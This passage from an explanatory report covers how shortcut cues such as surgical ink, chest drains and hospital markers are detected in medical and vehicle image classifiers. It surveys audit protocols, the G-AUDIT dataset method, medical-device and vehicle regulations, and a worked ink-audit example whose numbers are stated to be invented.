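| Method | What somebody must name first | Diffuse cues | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering of maps | Nothing | Unlikely to stand out | Internals, for LRP maps |
| Segment attribution tables | The region, such as "watermark" | Not covered | Depends on the type of map |
| OSCAR | The attribute, with a label for each training image | Partly covered | Internals, for Grad-CAM maps, and data to train two more networks |
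| Shortcut groups | The attribute, with a label for each training image | Partly covered | Same as OSCAR |
| Hiding the organ | The region that should matter | Detected but not identified | Scores only |
| RoentMod | The disease to add | Not tested | Scores only |
| Shortcut testing | The attribute, with a label for each patient | Covered | Repeated retraining |

These studies tested all seven methods only on research models. The closest work on deployed products is the audit that used generated images to test two phone apps for skin lesions, and it needed access to the apps' networks.

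The easiest methods to try on an X-ray product would be hiding the organ and adding a disease to the image. The product might reject an X-ray with a black rectangle as faulty, so subtle edits may be more practical. Clustering doesn't require an auditor to suspect a particular shortcut in advance, but an outside auditor would need access to the company's network to compute the LRP maps. The company could run any of the seven methods before release.

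## Audit protocols and official rules

An audit protocol sets out in advance which cues a company will test first, how bad a result must be to stop a release, and who makes that decision. Regulators and standards bodies decide which checks the company must carry out before and after it sells a product.

### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed protocol for medicine. It adapts a framework that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues wrote for companies auditing their own AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had argued a year earlier against relying on AI explanations in medicine.

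Their definition of an error is unusually broad. It includes a correct output that clearly comes from flawed reasoning, because the same reasoning is likely to produce wrong outputs later. Under this definition, a pneumonia model makes an error when it gives the right answer by recognising a hospital's marker.

| Step | What the auditors do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Define what the system is for, what it should improve and which outcomes would be unacceptable | Statements of intended use and intended impact |
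| Mapping | Trace the system and the care around it, list how each part could fail, and rank the risks | A failure analysis with a number for each risk |
| Collecting material | Gather test data, earlier evaluations, existing attribution maps and access to the model | A checklist, descriptions of the datasets, a diagram of the data's path and a summary of the model |
| Testing | Review errors, compare subgroups and try to make the system fail | Test results |
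| Reflection | Decide whether to retrain, restrict or withdraw the system | A plan for reducing the risks |
| After the audit | Share the findings and schedule the next audit | A summary report |

The number in the mapping step combines scores for how severe a failure would be, how often it would happen and how easily somebody would notice it in time. It only ranks the risks against one another. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or using it to set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

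Testing has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, auditors examine every wrong answer to find what the cases have in common. In subgroup testing, they measure performance separately for groups of patients or images, such as X-rays with chest drains or photographs with surgical ink. In adversarial testing, they change the input to provoke a failure, as DeGrave's team did by swapping markers on X-rays.

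In the first part of the audit, the auditors collect any existing attribution maps with the other material and use them, along with other tools, to look for patterns among the errors. Liu and colleagues consider these tools useful for exploration but weak evidence of risk on their own.

Error analysis tends to miss shortcuts that hold in the test images, because they produce mostly correct answers. If nearly every collapsed lung in the test set has a drain, there will be few errors to review. The auditors then depend on subgroup testing, which only helps if someone already suspects that the model relies on drains.

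The protocol gives low priority to obtaining the complete training data, on the grounds that training errors reveal little about errors in use and that companies guard the data. This is debatable for shortcuts, since Zech's team and Harkness's team both found cues by looking through the images. A written description of the dataset could replace that inspection only if it records where the images of each class came from. Access to the model's internals matters less. Liu and colleagues think auditors gain most of the benefit if they can submit new images and receive the scores.

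After testing, developers can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its instructions. A hospital can add human checks, exclude certain patients, standardise the markers on its X-rays or stop using the system. It can also agree in advance to withdraw the system immediately if performance falls below a set minimum. Liu and colleagues leave open who should do the audit, since few people have both the clinical and the technical training.

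### The hip-fracture audit

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) published a full example at the same time, in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. They audited their own research model, the Australian hip-fracture network that kept its accuracy in Badgeley's matching test. They had trained it on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 4,861 of which showed a fracture.

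The evaluation began with 400 X-rays of other patients, half with a fracture. The model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The team then tested it on 81 X-rays from Stanford without retraining it.

| Test | AUC | Fractures detected | X-rays without a fracture correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | 0.994 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford, threshold 0.62 | 0.980 | 75.0% | 100% |
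| Stanford, threshold 0.0001 | 0.980 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

At Stanford, the model still ranked the X-rays almost perfectly, but its scores for fractures were lower. With the threshold chosen in Adelaide, it missed 10 of 40 fractures, a result the team considered clinically unusable. Reporting only the AUC would have made the external test look like a success. Lowering the threshold restored the sensitivity, but the team chose the new value using the same 81 images, so a hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to set and check a threshold. The audit did not establish why the scores fell.

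The second failure concerned unusual bones. A radiologist reviewing all the errors in the 400 Adelaide X-rays noticed a disproportionate number of hips with Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a badly deformed joint. The team then labelled every such case. The model was wrong about three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, but Liu and colleagues still suggested closer monitoring and perhaps excluding such patients.

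The model also missed a clearly displaced fracture. The subgroup results did not reveal this error because the model's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures.

Grad-CAM maps suggested a possible reason for the missed fracture. They tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, part of a curve that radiologists also check, and rarely the outer edge, even where the fracture was plain to see. In the missed case, the broken pieces formed a plausible curve along the inner edge. The network may have mistaken this for an intact hip, but the researchers caution against concluding much from one error. They could have tested the idea by editing X-rays so that only the inner curve changed.

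An external test with a fixed threshold revealed the first failure, and a radiologist found the other two by reviewing errors. The maps suggested a hypothesis about one of them.

The audit did not test one likely shortcut, traces of the scanner. Badgeley's team had shown that a hip-fracture network can rely on them, but the Adelaide records did not include the scanner model, so the audit team could not compare results between scanners. All 400 test X-rays came from emergency patients, which prevented the network from using the department as a cue in that test. The audit took place before any clinical use, and the audit team planned a randomised trial next.

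### Auditing the data before training

An auditor can look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model by checking which facts about the images predict the label. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, introduced such a method. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to text and tables as G-AUDIT, which the general press covered in the summer of 2026.

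The method measures two things about each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the clinic. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here Y is the label, A is the attribute, and H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. Suppose a collection has 500 melanomas, 200 of them with ink, and 500 harmless moles, 50 of them with ink. The uncertainty about the label is 1 bit before anyone looks for ink. Of the 250 photographs with ink, 80% show a melanoma, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Of the 750 without ink, 40% do, which leaves 0.97 bits. The weighted average is 0.91 bits, so the utility of ink is about 0.09 bits. By the formula used for the hospital marker, ink alone would give an AUC of (1 + 0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.65. Drenkow and colleagues also rescale the utility so that a perfect predictor scores 1.

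The second measure, detectability, is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The program splits the dataset into parts, trains a network on all but one to predict the attribute, and tests it on the remaining part, repeating this until every image has a prediction. For skin lesions, it trains separate networks on malignant and benign images, because a single network might predict the patient's age by recognising cancer, which is more common in older people.

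An attribute with high utility and high detectability is a likely shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
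| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The program had resized every image to the same dimensions, yet the networks could still detect the original size. The researchers suggest that this size reveals the camera or the clinic. If a cancer clinic supplied most of the melanomas, a model could learn to recognise that clinic's camera. Skin colour has no utility in this collection because it doesn't predict the label, but this doesn't show that a model would be equally accurate on all skin colours.

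To estimate the possible damage, the team planted a mark in the images, varied how closely it followed the label, and tested the models on images where the link was reversed. When the mark was as useful as the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because few hospitals would have exactly the opposite pattern.

Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would automatically detect cues like chest drains and watermarks on X-rays, but it can do so only if someone has recorded which images contain them. The metadata they analysed had no labels for ink, so the audit could not flag it. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* gives the example of a model that predicted gender from photographs of eyes by relying on mascara. A dataset audit would find this only if the records mentioned make-up. An auditor also has to judge whether a flagged attribute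 is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of disease.

The Jerusalem Post's August 2026 article on G-AUDIT, *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, mentions an AI that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin. This is probably the Heidelberg ink test, in which the false positive rate rose by about 38 percentage points. Three of G-AUDIT's eight developers work at the FDA, but it is a research method that the agency does not require.

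### Checks on incoming images

A check on incoming images can keep a cue that auditors already know about from reaching the model. The hip-fracture system automatically identifies and excludes X-rays with metal implants, because the team had trained it only on hips without earlier surgery. The researchers removed 18,981 of 69,344 hip images from their Adelaide data for that reason.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (AIX-COVNET Collaboration, 2025) describes a set of tools developed with data from 39 centres in seven countries, using both traditional methods and AI. A check for inverted brightness would have caught the emergency-department X-rays that Zech's team found by eye.

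Image processing can also reduce diffuse cues. Liu and colleagues plot brain scans from four hospitals by the patterns that vary most between images. The unprocessed scans separate by hospital, but they no longer do after careful adjustment. This lowers the risk of a shortcut, though a network might still identify the hospital from patterns too small to appear in the plot.

A dermatology product could likewise detect ink and refuse to give a score, which would enforce the instruction that FotoFinder now relies on doctors to follow. The auditors would need to test the ink detector separately, and doctors could not use the product on moles they had marked as suspicious.

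### How many studies test for shortcuts

Few researchers use any of these methods. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues) reviews 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analyses 37 that detect or reduce shortcuts. It concludes that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. The abstract gives no percentage, and we can't estimate one from the 37 papers because the reviewers selected them for addressing the problem.

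An external test is a simpler precaution, but only about a third of medical AI imaging studies include one, according to a finding cited by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI require an analysis of errors, according to Liu and colleagues, but most imaging models never reach a trial.

### Rules for medical devices

#### United States

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device in the United States, and its guidance describes what it expects in an application. Guidance is not binding, but a company that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the agency some other way.

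The most relevant document is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) summarises it as covering design, development, deployment and maintenance as well as the application itself. The FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority part of its list of planned guidance. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency expects developers to describe the model's architecture openly, validate it across representative populations, address bias early and monitor performance after release. Developers can describe the architecture without providing an attribution map for each prediction. Addressing bias comes closest to testing for shortcuts, but a company could balance its data by age and sex without ever checking whether the model relies on ink.

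Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe planned changes to its model in the original application and then make them without applying again. The plan must include tests of each modified version. This process could speed up the repair of a shortcut if the company had foreseen that kind of retraining.

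Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. But a shortcut may cause harm that nobody recognises as a malfunction, such as the removal of a mole after a false alarm. Actively monitoring accuracy would be more useful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it and found an AUC of only 0.63. The hospitals had not noticed the problem in routine care.

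#### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation, one of two sets of rules for diagnostic software in Europe, has applied since May 2021. Transition periods for older devices end in 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class. Manufacturers must show that a device performs as intended under normal conditions of use, manage foreseeable risks, collect data after release and report serious incidents. The regulation doesn't mention shortcuts or require explanations of individual outputs.

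The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Developers must manage risks, examine their data for bias and show that the system is accurate and robust. They must also design it so that users can interpret its output and oversee its use, and monitor it after release. An attribution map could help a company meet the interpretation requirement, but the Act prescribes no method. The Act also does not mention shortcuts, although its data and robustness requirements would cover them.

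These high-risk requirements are not yet in force. The EU's member states gave final approval to a set of amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's own list of high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026.

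According to Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, the amendments are also meant to remove double regulation. A device maker may therefore be able to meet some of the Act's requirements through the device rules. Until 2028, a skin-lesion product in Europe is regulated mainly under the Medical Device Regulation.

### Rules and standards for vehicles

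In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no agency approves driving software before release. The EU's AI Act leaves most vehicle requirements to separate EU approval rules. Much of the guidance on driving software therefore comes from voluntary industry standards.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in glare may be working as its engineers built it. In the standard's terms, a circumstance that exposes such a weakness is a triggering condition. Developers have to look for these conditions, test the system under them, and keep watching for new ones after release. They also sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink the hazardous groups.

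A context shortcut fits this scheme well. Shetty's team found that deleting a car from an image can change how a network labels the road, so an engineer could list "road without cars" as a triggering condition. But the engineer couldn't learn from the standard alone that this scene needs testing.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers the requirements for an AI component, the data for training and testing it, the evidence that it is safe, and monitoring in use. A developer can use explanations as supporting evidence, but the standard does not require attribution maps. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and to update it with data from the road. Both standards require developers to deal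 with weaknesses in their training data, so they come closer to addressing shortcuts than the other vehicle rules do, but neither prescribes a specific test for shortcuts.

United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in countries that apply them, including EU members, but not in the United States. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. It allows these systems only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, which avoids much of the difficulty of recognising people on city streets, though its tests still include a pedestrian crossing the lane. The manufacturer must also pass an audit of its safety management, fit a recorder and monitor the system in use. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and brake under the driver's supervision and also requires monitoring. Broader UN rules for automated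 driving, built around a safety case, were due for a vote in June 2026.

The main American rule is a 2021 NHTSA order, amended in 2025. It requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated or driver-assistance system was running within 30 seconds of the impact, and to report the most serious within five days. The reports can lead to a defect investigation, but they don't describe what the software detected.

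| Rule or standard | Explanations | Tests under changed conditions | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Openness about the model's design | Different patient populations | Expected |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Not required | Normal use and foreseeable risks | Required |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 and 2028 | Output that users can interpret | Accuracy and robustness | Required |
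| ISO 21448 | Not required | Central to the standard | Included |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional evidence | Included | Included |
| UL 4600 | A safety argument for the whole vehicle | Included | Included |
| UN Regulation 157 | Not required | Track and road tests | Required |
| US crash-reporting order | Not required | Not covered | Crashes only |

None of these rules or standards was created in response to a documented shortcut. The device rules extend older safety law to software, the vehicle standards came from work on engineering hazards, and the American order responded to crashes. The medical algorithmic audit takes its structure from corporate auditing and engineering, but Liu and colleagues based several of its tests on documented shortcuts, including ink and chest drains. The G-AUDIT paper cites some of the same cases as motivation.

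### An audit of a classifier suspected of reading ink

The published steps can be combined into one audit. Suppose a company plans to sell a program that scores photographs of moles for melanoma, and a dermatologist who knows about the ink result from Heidelberg suspects that the program relies on surgical ink. The numbers below are invented.

The auditors first write down that the program is for dermatologists who use a dermatoscope, and that it should reduce unnecessary removals without missing melanomas. They then check how ink gets into the photographs. If a clinic marks moles before photographing them, ink will be common, and a score changed by ink could lead to surgery. The risk is much lower if nurses photograph the moles before marking them. Before seeing any results, the auditors also decide that ink may add no more than 2 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

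Next they examine the training data. The records probably don't include ink, so someone has to label it, at least in a random sample. If the sample looks like the earlier example, with ink on 40% of the melanomas and 10% of the harmless moles, ink clearly helps predict melanoma, and a network can easily detect a purple line. The shortcut was therefore available to the model, but they don't yet know whether the model uses it.

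The auditors then compute attribution maps for many photographs, with and without ink, and compare the average importance of the ink with that of the lesion. If the maps highlight the ink, that would support the suspicion that the model relies on it, but Clark's watermark experiment showed that maps can highlight a conspicuous mark that the model has learned to ignore. If the maps don't highlight the ink, that would not rule out a shortcut either. The maps are most useful for suggesting further tests. If they often highlight the edge of the frame, for instance, the auditors can add a test with cropped photographs.

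Paired photographs decide the question. A dermatologist photographs 200 harmless moles, marks the skin and photographs them again. The program scores all 400 pictures with its normal threshold:

| Result for the same harmless mole | Moles |
|---|---|
| No alarm in either photograph | 160 |
| Alarm in both | 12 |
| Alarm only with ink | 24 |
| Alarm only without ink | 4 |

The false-alarm rate rises from 16 in 200 (8%) to 36 in 200 (18%). Only the 28 moles whose result changed carry information about the difference. If ink had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur about twice in 10,000 audits. The 95% interval for the increase is

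0.10 ± 1.96 × √(28 − 20²/200) / 200 = 0.10 ± 0.05

so ink adds between 5 and 15 points. Even the lower end is above the limit, and the program fails, whatever the maps show.

The team should also take a second unmarked photograph of each mole, to measure how often the result changes from retaking the photograph alone. It should repeat the test with the different pens and marks that clinics use, because the Heidelberg work on scale bars showed that one form of a cue can be harmless while another severely degrades performance. The test must also include enough moles to justify a pass. If no result changed, about 150 moles would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that ink changes fewer than 2% of results.

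Melanomas also need paired photographs, with and without ink, taken before surgery. The most dangerous result is a melanoma that the program flags only when ink is present, because the program would miss it in a patient whose doctor had not already become suspicious and marked the skin.

The company could raise the threshold, which would reduce the false alarms on inked moles but could also make the program miss unmarked melanomas. It could tell doctors to photograph moles before inking them, which is easy but depends on their compliance, and enforce the rule with a check that rejects inked pictures. Retraining addresses the cause. Müller and Berens compared methods and found that the best models came from showing the network the under-represented combinations more often, which here would be inked harmless moles and unmarked melanomas, and training it to keep the disease and the confounder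 in separate parts of its internal representation. Combining the two worked better than rebalancing alone and took a similar amount of computing, but they tested it on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans, not on skin.

The auditors repeat the paired test on the retrained program with new moles, because the company might have tuned it to the first 200. After release, clinics store each photograph with its score, a note of any ink, and the laboratory result if the doctor removes the mole. The company repeats the test whenever it updates the model or supports a new lens, and withdraws the program if the increase in false alarms again exceeds the 2-point limit.
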